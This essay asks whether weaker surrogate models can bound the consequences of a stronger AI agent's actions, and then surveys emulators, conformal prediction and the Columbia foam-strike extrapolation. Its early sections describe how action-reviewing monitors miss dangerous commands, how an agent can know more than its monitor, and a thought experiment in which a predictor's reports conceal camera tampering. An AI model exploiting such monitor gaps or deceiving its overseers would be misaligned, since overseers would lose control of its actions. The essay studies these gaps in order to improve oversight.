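# Using weaker surrogate models to predict the consequences of a stronger system's actions

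## What is a surrogate model, and what would it mean for one to bound an action's consequences?

A surrogate model is a fast model that people use in place of a slow or expensive system to predict what that system would do. Engineers rely on them heavily. For example, an engineer designing an aircraft wing needs to compare many possible shapes, but simulating the airflow around just one can take hours or days, so simulating ten thousand would take too long. Instead, the engineer simulates a few dozen well-chosen shapes, fits a simpler mathematical model to the results, and uses that model to search for the best wing.

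How far to trust the answer depends a lot on which inputs those few dozen runs covered. The engineer drew the training and test runs from a range of inputs called the design space, and outside that range the surrogate is extrapolating. Some surrogates also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. A statistical surrogate that does this for a computer simulation is called an emulator. The most common kind, a Gaussian process, gives higher uncertainty the further an input is from the training runs.

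The wing designer can check the surrogate's predictions safely. Once the surrogate has identified a promising wing, the designer runs the full simulation on it, and a bad prediction wastes only a day of computing. Checking is no longer safe when the input is an action in the world, because taking the action even once may do the damage. The problem is worse if a more capable system chose the action for reasons the surrogate can't capture.

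A strong model might act as an agent that looks after a company's server, writing commands to list files, restart a service or delete a folder. Before a command runs, a much smaller model reads it, predicts what it will do, and blocks it if the predicted damage is too large. The small model is the surrogate, standing in for the server. The strong agent is the chooser, the more capable system that selects the actions. The whole arrangement is a predictive guardrail, a check that predicts an action's consequences and can block the action before it happens.

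Companies already use similar systems. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's, in which a classifier running on the model Sonnet 4.6 reviews a coding agent's riskier commands and is instructed to judge their real-world impact, not just their surface text. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart for its coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross a security boundary. These reviewers mostly decide whether to allow or block an action, whereas the small model in the example returns a forecast.

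These classifiers are useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier caught it 89% of the time. But catching 89% of dangerous commands doesn't limit the consequences of the other 11%, and neither company claims that it does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the check "is not a deterministic security guarantee."

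### Predicting the action and predicting its effect

Predicting which action a strong model will take is a different problem from predicting the consequences of a given action. A weak model may be able to predict the consequences even if it would have to be as strong as the other model to predict which action it will take.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the disk fills up, an agent's policy might be to delete temporary files with probability 0.9 and compress old logs with probability 0.1. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, builds on this distinction. Predicting the agent's next command requires a model of its policy, but the small reviewer needs only a world model because the agent gives it the command.

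The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in the essay *Belief in Intelligence* that a weak chess player can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves but can predict that Kasparov will win. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Even so, a weak player can examine a move once it has been played. For example, a club player who would never have found a grandmaster's rook sacrifice can see what the rook now attacks and work out what happens if the opponent takes it.

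The club player can look only four moves ahead, while the grandmaster may have calculated twelve, so the club player can miss consequences that the grandmaster foresaw. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia article on reasoning about smarter agents, gives a related example. Suppose you write down your probabilities for the next move of Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, and a machine called RandomBlue then plays by drawing moves at random from your list. You assign the same probabilities to both machines' moves. But if RandomBlue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas if Deep Blue does, you have probably missed something. So the reviewer on the server should treat a strange command from a strong agent as a sign that its own forecast may be incomplete.

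Yudkowsky's way of predicting the outcome doesn't help the reviewer either. It works for Kasparov because everyone knows he wants to win. The reviewer can infer from an agent's competence that the server will end up how the agent wants it, but that is reassuring only if the reviewer already knows what the agent wants.

The Qwen Team tested how well various models predict a server's terminal output, which is one measure of how good they are as world models of a server. It recorded what real terminals printed in response to commands from Claude models, then had a judge model score each prediction against the real output. The best terminal score, by Claude Opus 4.8, was about 59 out of 100. This doesn't mean its predictions were right 59% of the time, because the judge gave partial credit for things like correct format. The score also measures how well a model predicts printed text, not harm,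 and a command can wipe a disk without printing anything. Still, a best score of about 59 makes it hard to conclude that predicting what a known command will do is the easy part.

### Calibration, and how far a policy has moved

Suppose the company tests its small model on 10,000 logged commands from last year's agent, called the reference policy because it supplied the commands. The test might show that the small model is calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match observed frequencies over a specified population of cases. For example, if it gave 200 of the commands a 10% chance of losing data, about 20 of them lost data.

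A predictor can be calibrated without knowing which outcomes are more likely. In an example from Arbital, someone who assigns 5% to each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves is guaranteed to be calibrated, even if they know nothing about chess. Likewise, if 1% of logged commands do damage, a reviewer that gives every command a 1% chance of doing damage is perfectly calibrated but never flags any of them.

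A bound, like an error rate, is always relative to a population of actions. When Anthropic first tested its classifier, the full system let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, but 17% of 52 dangerous commands that agents had attempted in real sessions. (With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.) In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Predicting harm therefore requires judging what the user agreed to as well as predicting what happens to the files.

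Now the company installs this year's agent, which has a different policy. An action's likelihood ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Here are some made-up numbers for the moment when the disk fills up.

| Command | Reference policy | New policy | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete temporary files | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
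| Compress old logs | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Resize a live disk partition | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the new policy. With natural logarithms, that is 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.3 × ln 3.3 + 0.2 × ln 20, or about 0.67. Two identical policies have a KL divergence of zero.

An average like this can hide a high error rate on the command that matters. Suppose the small model is always right about the top two commands and wrong half the time about resizing partitions. Its error rate rises from 0.5% on last year's commands to 10% on this year's because resizing has become more common, even though the model hasn't changed. If the new agent does something the reference policy never did, the log contains no examples of it and the likelihood ratio is infinite. A capable agent might drift toward just those commands because of how it selects actions,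 which is a large question of its own.

### A guess, an interval and a bound

Suppose the agent wants to delete an old cache folder. There are three quite different things the small model could offer.

A surrogate model could give a best guess, for example that a command will free 40 GB and break nothing. A model can have a tiny average error over thousands of such guesses and still be catastrophically wrong about one of them.

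It could give an interval: the command will free between 30 and 50 GB, by a method that is right 95% of the time. There's a simple and rather beautiful way to get such intervals, known as split conformal prediction. Take 99 logged commands that played no part in fitting the model, and compute how far off the model was on each. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest; say it is 10 GB. Then report every new guess as plus or minus 10 GB. If the new command comes from the same source as the 99, the interval contains the truth with probability at least 95%, however bad the underlying model is. (A bad model just gets wide intervals.)

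Or the surrogate could give a bound, an upper limit on harm stated with its assumptions and the probability that it holds. For example, it could predict that a command will destroy at most 1 GB of unrecoverable data, with probability at least 99.9%, provided that no other disk is attached inside the folder.

A 95% interval is not a bound, though people often treat it as one. It doesn't limit how bad the misses are. For the 5% of commands whose results fall outside it, the prediction could be off by 11 GB, or the command could destroy the company. The 95% is also an average over all commands, so the misses can be concentrated in one kind of command. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for 0% of patients under 25. On the server, if 50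 of every 1,000 commands touch the production database, a valid 95% method can be wrong about every one of them.

Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful 95% guarantee for each individual case. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact case ever recurs, any method with that guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length. This is because data about other inputs can't rule out a sudden jump in the outcome at a new input. Shell commands aren't continuous, but long ones rarely repeat in the same circumstances, so the practical difficulty is much the same.

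Guaranteeing coverage for groups of commands, rather than for each command, is still demanding. To guarantee 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, 99.5% coverage overall is enough, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. For groups as rare as one command in a thousand, the overall figure rises to 99.995%, and split conformal prediction then needs 19,999 test commands before it returns a finite interval. Truly dangerous commands may well be rarer than one in a thousand.

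### Two expectations of the same action

The problems so far have been statistical. Another problem, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has done much to articulate, is that the overseer and the AI can have different expectations about the same action.

In the cache folder example, the agent listed the folder's contents ten minutes earlier and found that a disk with the only copy of the customer backups is attached inside it. The small model was not given that listing, so it predicts that the command will destroy nothing of value, while the agent predicts that it will destroy 400 GB of backups. The predictions differ because the small model had less information, not because it reasoned badly.

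Some real systems have gaps like this by design. Anthropic's classifier originally received the user's messages and the agent's commands. It did not receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain planted instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up. By August 2026, the company was giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository holds unsaved work when a command could discard it.

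Giving the surrogate more context won't always let it predict as well as the agent, because the agent may also understand more of what they both see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and humans approve the plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans tamper with the cameras. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the footage, but the humans model the same plan using their own concepts and see a safe diamond.

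Training a "reporter" to answer questions about what is really happening may not fix this, because the training data are easy cases in which a weak AI ran the vault and humans could follow everything. Two different reporters fit those cases perfectly. One translates the predictor's information about the vault, and the other works out what a human would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when a stronger AI picks a plan that humans can't follow. The second reporter then answers that the diamond is safe if the footage would convince a human of it, even if the diamond is gone.

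This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues say they don't know which reporter would result from training. I still think the lesson for surrogates holds.

You can't determine which kind of reporter or reviewer you have from a perfect record on actions chosen by a weak system. Taylor et al. (2016) listed a version of this problem, which they called "informed oversight," among eight open problems in AI alignment.

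Any bound on the cache command's consequences therefore has to rest on a defensible assumption, and there are four main kinds. The company could rely on a tested range, assuming that the command resembles ones it has already tried and that harm doesn't change sharply between similar commands. It could rely on a tested population of actions, assuming that this year's agent chooses commands much as last year's did, or differs by a known amount.

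It could also keep a set of plausible hypotheses about how the server is set up, and take the worst outcome that any of them predicts. That gives a real upper limit as long as one of the hypotheses is correct, so someone has to have thought of the attached backup disk. Or it could check the action directly, for instance by running the command on a copy of the server and seeing what disappears. For that to work, the copy needs a backup disk attached in the same place.

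## How does an emulator of a slow simulator estimate its own error?

Relying on a tested range means assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs. In the 1980s, statisticians worked out how to quantify that assumption for simulators, which are computer programs that model a physical system, like the slow airflow program in the wing example. A simulator usually returns the same output for the same input, so there is no random noise to average away. The only uncertainty is about what it would return for inputs nobody has run.

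*Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) set out what became the standard method. It treats the unknown output curve as one random draw from a large family of smooth curves. The randomness represents ignorance of the curve, not randomness in the simulator. Each run reduces that ignorance by ruling out the curves that don't pass through the simulator's output, which are most of the family. The remaining curves agree closely near the runs and spread apart elsewhere, and this spread is the emulator's estimate of its own error.

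Gramacy's *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of a textbook on surrogates, traces the mathematics behind emulators back to kriging, a geostatistics technique from the 1960s.

### From a few runs to a mean and a variance

The first step is to choose the input settings at which to run the simulator. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, recommends spacing them well rather than choosing them at random, which leaves clumps and gaps. A common method is the Latin hypercube. For 20 runs, it divides the range of each input into 20 slices and places the runs so that every slice of every input contains exactly one. O'Hagan suggests generating 100 such plans and keeping the one whose two closest runs are furthest apart.

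After running the simulator at those inputs, the statistician must specify how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. Statisticians usually assume a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A common choice for the correlation between two outputs is the squared exponential, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length-scale. The correlation is 0.61 when the inputs are one length-scale apart and 0.01 when they are three apart. If the simulator has several input variables, each gets its own length-scale, because the output may respond sharply to one and barely to another.

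The emulator's prediction at a new input x is then a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

m(x) = μ + tᵀA⁻¹(y − μ)

v(x) = σ²(1 − tᵀA⁻¹t)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance assumed before any runs, and y is the list of outputs from the runs. The list t holds the correlation between x and each run, and the table A holds the correlations among the runs themselves. The mean starts at μ and moves toward the outputs of nearby runs. The variance starts at σ² and shrinks as x gets closer to the runs. Multiplying by A⁻¹ prevents double counting, since two runs at almost the same input tell you little more than one. At an input where the simulator has already run, the variance is zero. (If μ also has to be estimated from the runs, the variance gets an extra term.)

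The variance formula doesn't include the outputs y, so for a given σ² and length-scale, the stated error depends only on which inputs the simulator was run on. Surprising outputs can widen the intervals only by changing the estimates of σ² and the length-scale.

### Two runs and two length-scales

For example, an emulator of a one-input simulator might have a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a length-scale of 1, and be fitted to runs at x = 0 and x = 1. The correlation between the two runs is exp(−1/2), or 0.6065. The midpoint, x = 0.5, has a correlation of exp(−1/8), or 0.8825, with each of them. Because the midpoint is equally far from both runs, the variance formula simplifies to 1 − 2 × 0.8825² / (1 + 0.6065), which is about 0.030. This gives a standard deviation of about 0.17.

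At x = 3 the correlations are only 0.011 with the first run and 0.135 with the second, and the standard deviation is 0.99, almost the same as before any runs. At x = 300 it is still 1. The emulator's stated uncertainty therefore grows with distance only up to a ceiling, which somebody assumed or estimated from the tested range.

With a length-scale of 3 instead, the standard deviation at x = 3 falls from 0.99 to 0.38, although the simulator and the runs are the same. If the two runs returned 0.5 and 0.9, the predictions would be as follows, with one standard deviation after each mean.

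| Input | Length-scale 1 | Length-scale 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0.5 | 0.77 ± 0.17 | 0.71 ± 0.02 |
| x = 3 | 0.13 ± 0.99 | 1.22 ± 0.38 |

Suppose an output below zero would be dangerous. At x = 3, the range within two standard deviations of the mean is about −1.8 to 2.1 for the first emulator and 0.5 to 2.0 for the second. This input would therefore be judged safe using the second emulator but not the first.

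The two runs can't settle which emulator to believe. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.9 are only about 1.4 times as likely under the longer length-scale as under the shorter one. Even two identical outputs of 0.7 would favor the longer one by just 2.6 to 1. (Outputs of 1 and −1 would count heavily against it, because a slowly varying curve can't drop that fast.)

### How wrong the stated error can be

With more runs, statisticians can estimate the length-scales, but *Robust Gaussian Stochastic Process Emulation* (Gu, Wang and Berger, 2017) describes these parameters as "notoriously difficult to estimate." The usual method, maximum likelihood, is unstable. It can produce a length-scale that is far too short, and one such estimate, for a single input, is enough to make all the runs look unrelated to each other. The emulator then predicts nearly the same value everywhere except very close to a run. Gu and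 colleagues get more stable estimates by adding a prior distribution that rules out such extremes.

Many users treat the estimated length-scales as exact, so the stated variance leaves out the error in estimating them. Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989), in *Designs for Computer Experiments*, give an example of how far the stated error can be from the actual error. They fitted an emulator to 79 runs of a methane combustion simulator with seven uncertain reaction rates, then ran the simulator at 200 random new inputs. The average squared error was two to three times what the emulator's formula gave. They describe this as the right order of magnitude, and it's good enough for many engineering purposes. But if the errors were normally distributed, an interval labelled 95% would have contained the simulator's output only about 74% to 83% of the time.

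Chen, Loeppky and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis Methods for Computer Experiments*, found a similar shortfall in coverage on a standard test function for water flow through a borehole. A more fully Bayesian method came close to 95% coverage there. But its intervals also covered too little on a simulator of how light reflects off a plant canopy. On that simulator, intervals from plugged-in estimates did well with a more flexible correlation function. No single approach seems to estimate its own error accurately on every simulator.

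An emulator's error also depends on luck in choosing the runs. Chen and colleagues fitted the same kind of emulator to the borehole function using two plans of 27 runs each. The plans had identical spacing and differed only in which input got which column of settings. On a scale where 1 means no better than always guessing the average output, the emulator's typical error was 0.08 with one plan and 0.47 with the other. An engineer could not have used the spacing to tell in advance which plan was worse.

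An emulator can also estimate a simulator's average output accurately and still be badly wrong in one region. O'Hagan's tutorial uses the function x + 3 sin(x/2) as a toy simulator and estimates its average output when x is uncertain, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. An emulator fitted to just three runs gave 5.958, and the true answer is 5.966. Running the toy simulator at random inputs would take about 500 runs to match the emulator's stated precision. Yet between x = 5 and x = 7 the emulator's mean rises above 7, while the true function falls to about 5.9. The error hardly affects the average because x is rarely that large. But anyone using the emulator to find the largest output would have chosen inputs in this region, because the emulator overestimates the output there.

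### Checking an emulator on fresh runs

The obvious way to check an emulator is to run the simulator at new inputs and compare the results with the emulator's predictions. *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) describes how to make this comparison properly, using three main numbers.

The simplest check is the standardized error, which is the true output minus the predicted mean, divided by the stated standard deviation. If the emulator is sound, few of these errors should be above 2 or below −2. Several large errors with the same sign in one region suggest that the emulator's mean is off there, and large errors close to the original runs suggest that the length-scale is too long. A single large error could be bad luck or a local problem, and a few more simulator runs nearby can help tell which.

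The second number is interval coverage, the share of new outputs that fall inside their 95% intervals.

The third is the Mahalanobis distance, which checks all the errors together:

D = (y* − m)ᵀV⁻¹(y* − m)

Here y* is the list of new outputs, m is the list of predicted means, and V is the table of variances and covariances the emulator assigns to those outputs. If the emulator is sound, D should on average equal the number of new runs.

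The Mahalanobis distance is needed because errors at neighboring inputs should be correlated. Suppose an emulator gives the errors at two neighboring inputs a correlation of 0.95, and the standardized errors turn out to be +1 and −1. Both outputs lie well inside their intervals, but a correlation that high implies that the two errors would almost certainly have the same sign and a similar size. The distance is 40, when it should be around 2.

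In their first example, Bastos and O'Hagan fitted an emulator to 20 runs of a made-up simulator with two inputs, then tested it on 25 new runs. Of the 25 outputs, 23 fell inside the emulator's 95% intervals, about as many as expected. The squared standardized errors added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25. But the Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, far above its expected value of 25, given a standard deviation of 12.4. The largest discrepancies came at small values of the first input, where the function changes quickly and the emulator's length-scale was too long.

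Bastos and O'Hagan then refitted the emulator using all 45 runs plus five more from the troublesome region. The length-scale for the first input fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and the estimated variance rose by about half. On 30 new runs the distance was 51, which was still high against an expected 30 but much less concerning than before.

Their second example was the plant canopy simulator, where the simpler checks failed too. After 150 training runs, only 80 of 100 new outputs fell inside their 95% intervals, and the distance was 750 against an expected 100. The simulator behaves differently once one of its five inputs passes 700, but the emulator assumed the same variability everywhere. Bastos and O'Hagan changed the form of the emulator, added 50 of the test runs to the training set and tested on the other 50. Coverage rose to 94% and the distance fell to 64 against an expected 50. This is a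 real improvement, but the second test was easier than it looks because they had no access to the simulator and had to reuse runs that had shown them what to fix.

With so few test runs, these checks provide little evidence about rare, large errors. Even if an emulator's intervals miss 11% of the time, 25 randomly chosen test runs will all fall inside them about one time in twenty. Bastos and O'Hagan point out that the test runs also have to cover every part of the input range where someone intends to use the emulator. Otherwise the emulator can pass and still be wrong in the part that nobody sampled.

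### Combining cheap and expensive simulators

Sometimes there is a cheaper simulator of the same system, for example one that divides an oil reservoir into fewer, larger blocks. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, show how to combine many runs of the cheap version with a few of the expensive one, and they use two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. Engineers call this multi-fidelity modelling. The model behind it is a simple equation:

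expensive(x) = ρ × cheap(x) + δ(x)

The number ρ rescales the fast simulator's output, and δ(x) is the remaining difference from the slow simulator's output, modeled with its own Gaussian process. The statistician first fits an emulator to the fast runs, then estimates ρ and δ from the slow runs, which are usually made at some of the same inputs. This works well when the difference between the simulators is smaller or smoother than the output itself, because a few slow runs are then enough to learn it. Forrester's *Black-box calibration for complex systems simulation* applies a similar idea to aerodynamics, correcting a fast two-dimensional airflow program with sparse data from a better source.

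If the expensive runs share their inputs with cheap runs, and ρ and the other parameters are known, the variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

v(x) = ρ² × v_cheap(x) + v_δ(x)

More runs of the fast simulator can shrink the first part to zero, but they don't reduce the second. In the earlier example, the slow simulator was run at x = 0 and x = 1. Suppose a fast version runs so quickly that its output is known at every x, ρ is 1, and the difference δ has a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and a length-scale of 1. The emulator's stated standard deviation at x = 3 then falls from 0.99 to 0.20.

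The fivefold improvement may be real, but nobody has run the slow simulator anywhere near x = 3. The 0.20 depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two simulators differ by about as much there as they do between 0 and 1. If the fast simulator leaves out physics that only matters at large x, running it a million times at x = 3 won't reveal the omission.

### The gap between the simulator and reality

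All the errors so far are distances between an emulator and a simulator. The simulator itself may be wrong about the world. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan added a term for this, which they called model inadequacy and which most people now call model discrepancy. It is the systematic difference between reality and the simulator's output that remains even with the best possible settings. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, writes their equation as follows, in slightly different symbols:

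observation = ρ × simulator(x, θ) + d(x) + noise

Here θ stands for uncertain physical constants, d(x) is the discrepancy, and the noise is measurement error. The discrepancy has its own Gaussian process, fitted to real observations. The equation has the same form as the multi-fidelity one, with reality in place of the slow simulator.

*Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives a simple example. A ball starts at a height of 8 with a downward speed of 1, under gravity of 10. The simulator leaves out the air resistance that slows the ball, so after one unit of time it predicts a height of 2.0, when the real height is about 3.5. Lowering gravity in the simulator to about 7 would correct the prediction at that moment, but no values of gravity and starting speed match the real fall at every moment. An emulator could reproduce the original simulator exactly, and correctly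 report zero error relative to it, while its prediction was still about 1.5 below the ball's real height.

Estimating the discrepancy requires real observations, and O'Hagan admits that there is usually very little information about its form. This is a serious limitation when the real event is what we want to avoid, and it gets worse outside the range of the observations.

### Error bounds from the equations themselves

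Some surrogates come with an error bound that doesn't involve probabilities. Such bounds are possible when the simulator solves a known set of equations. The best-known surrogate of this kind is the reduced-basis method.

A program that calculates how a bridge bends under a load might solve the equation Ku = f, where f lists the forces on the bridge, u lists how far each of 100,000 points moves, and K is a table of stiffnesses that depends on the design, such as the thickness of the girders. Solving for 100,000 unknowns is slow. But bridges with slightly different girders bend in similar ways, so an engineer can solve the full equations for 20 thicknesses and approximate any other solution as a weighted sum of those 20 solutions. Finding the weights means solving 20 equations instead of 100,000.

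Now put the approximate solution, call it ũ, back into the original equations. It won't satisfy them exactly. What is left over, r = f − Kũ, is called the residual, and for the bridge it is the force that remains unbalanced. Since the exact solution satisfies Ku = f, subtracting gives K(u − ũ) = r. The unknown error is therefore the movement that the unbalanced force would cause. If the bridge resists every possible pattern of movement with a stiffness of at least α, then

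‖u − ũ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / α

where the double bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. For example, if the unbalanced force is 2 newtons and α is 1,000 newtons per meter, the error is at most 2 millimeters. The engineer gets this limit without ever computing the exact solution.

The bound holds for each design separately, whether a random number generator, an optimizer or an adversary chose the girder thickness. This is a big advantage over error estimates that rely on a sample of typical inputs. The engineer can also use the bound to choose runs, by evaluating it over many thicknesses, running the full program where it is largest, adding that solution to the collection and repeating. The bound also shows when the method is unreliable, because a design close to buckling has an α close to zero, which makes the bound very large.

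A Gaussian process can't offer this because it uses only the simulator's outputs, not the equations that produced them. For the certificate, the engineer needs the equations in a form that makes the residual quick to compute. This typically means splitting K into a few fixed pieces whose weights change with the design, so the program can do the heavy calculations once, in advance.

The engineer also needs a proven lower limit on α for every design under consideration. Guessing α from a few tested designs would make the bound only an estimate. Proving this limit can take a lot of computing, and if the limit is far below the true α, the bound may be too wide to be useful.

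Errors are harder to bound for nonlinear equations, because the engineer then needs to know how quickly the equations' derivatives can change, and the standard theorems apply only if the residual is already small enough. In simulations that advance through time, each step can amplify earlier errors, so the bound may grow exponentially with the length of the simulation. Even a perfect certificate compares the surrogate only with the full program, so the 2 millimeters don't account for a corroded joint that the program leaves out.

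A limit on steepness gives a cruder bound but requires less knowledge. Suppose we can prove that a simulator's output never changes by more than 2 when x changes by 1. If runs return 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 1, the output at x = 3 must be between −3.1 and 4.9. This interval is wider than both Gaussian process intervals, but it's certain. The limit of 2 can't be derived from the runs, though. The average slope between them is 0.4, but the function could be far steeper anywhere between or beyond them.

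Either kind of certificate seems hard to get for the agent's commands on the server. Checking a forecast against the exact rules the server follows more or less means running the command. Steepness has no useful limit either, since one stray space in a file path can turn a command that clears a cache into one that wipes a disk.

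## What happens when a surrogate is used outside the range it was tested on?

People sometimes use a surrogate outside its tested range because the event that worries them has never happened before. In January 2003, engineers used a quick formula named Crater as a surrogate to judge whether a large piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes.

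### Crater and the foam strike

About 82 seconds after launch, the foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Cameras recorded the strike but didn't show the damage. Boeing analysts estimated from the film that the foam was moving at about 750 feet per second. One of their two size estimates was 20 by 16 by 6 inches.

They then turned to Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from the heat of re-entry:

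p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole. L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and V is how fast it moves into the surface. V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 is an empirical constant. Engineers developed the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985.

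The tests behind Crater used ice and foam projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches, fired or dropped onto single tiles. Nobody tested larger pieces, because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle. The Board compared the tested limits with the values in the *Columbia* analysis.

| Quantity | Tested limits | *Columbia* analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Debris density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
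| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

Shape, density and speed were within the limits, but size was far outside them. The Board's best estimate of the volume, 1,200 cubic inches, is 400 times that of the largest test piece. During the flight, the team believed the ratio could be as high as 640, which matches the estimated dimensions of 20 by 16 by 6 inches.

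The formula still returns a number for foam of that size. With the same speed, density and tile, it predicts a hole about six times as deep as it does for the largest test block. For the strike on *Columbia*, Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. If the prediction was right, hot gas during re-entry could reach the aluminum underneath and burn through it.

The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so they regarded it as a "conservative" tool. The formula also ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile material above it. They concluded that the foam had probably not gone all the way through the tile.

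The denser layer was at least a physical reason to doubt Crater's prediction. The argument that Crater was conservative was much weaker. Crater's margin of safety is the ratio of predicted to actual damage, which can change with the size of the debris, and the tests had measured it only for small pieces.

Some made-up numbers show how a margin like this can disappear. Suppose Crater's predicted depth is proportional to the debris's diameter, while the real depth grows a little faster, as the diameter to the power 1.5. If Crater predicts twice the real depth at 1 inch, it predicts 3.2 times the real depth at 0.4 inches and 1.4 times at 2 inches. Crater would look conservative in every test in the range. But the margin would be gone at 4 inches, and at 6 inches Crater would predict about 18% less than the real depth.

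Nobody knows whether Crater behaved this way. The Board says only that its precision outside the tested limits is unknown. This uncertainty should have weakened the reassuring conclusion at least as much as the alarming one, but the engineers assumed Crater's bias would stay the same even though they didn't trust its prediction for a huge piece of foam.

The analysts did something similar with the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon panels rather than tiles. The surrogate for these panels was another formula, which engineers had checked in 1984 against ice cylinders less than an inch across and under 4 inches long. It predicted that debris arriving at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of the team's strike scenarios, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate a panel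 even at that angle.

Foam is far less dense than ice, but this piece was so large that it would have weighed about 1.7 pounds, more than twenty times as much as one of the ice cylinders. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but the team did no other analysis of the panels.

The team told the manager it briefed that the uncertainties were large. Images of the wing in orbit would have been a direct check. NASA and contractor staff asked for them three times, but managers never obtained any. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, managers expected the engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous rather than that it was safe. The surrogate couldn't prove either because it was being used so far outside the range it was tested on.

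On February 1, hot air entered the wing through a breach in the leading edge, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam had caused the breach. In later tests, investigators fired foam at leading-edge panels, and the damage ranged from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole. Because the fatal damage was to a panel, the accident doesn't show whether Crater was right about the tiles. But both surrogates had produced alarming results, and both times people discounted them because of what they knew about much smaller objects.

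### More data can make a wrong extrapolation more confident

Collecting more data inside the tested range and fitting the model more carefully can make predictions outside it worse if the model has the wrong form. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) studies this using a deliberately simple example, and *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015), a talk on the same work, gives the numbers.

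A machine turns effort, x, into work. The simulator assumes that work is β times x, where β is the machine's efficiency. The real β is 0.65, but the machine also loses work to friction, and the share it loses grows with effort. Its true output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), a curve that looks almost straight over a short range.

Now suppose a statistician ignores the friction and estimates β from observations with x between 0.1 and 4.

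| Observations | Estimate of β | Stated standard deviation | Standard deviations from the true 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |

With more observations, the estimate hardly moves, but the stated uncertainty keeps shrinking around the wrong value. The straight line fitted to the 91 observations predicts an output of 11.4 at x = 20, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 from the uncertainty in β. The machine's actual output there is 6.5. The line is off by only about 0.05 at x = 1.5, so a test inside the range would make it look quite good.

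O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. The simulator's temperature curve has roughly the right shape, but the cooling part is wrong. From 91 observations up to time 1, the simulator predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The real peak is 12.2. With observations up to time 2, the prediction falls to 14.8, but the standard deviation falls to 0.4, so the real peak is nearly seven standard deviations away instead of five.

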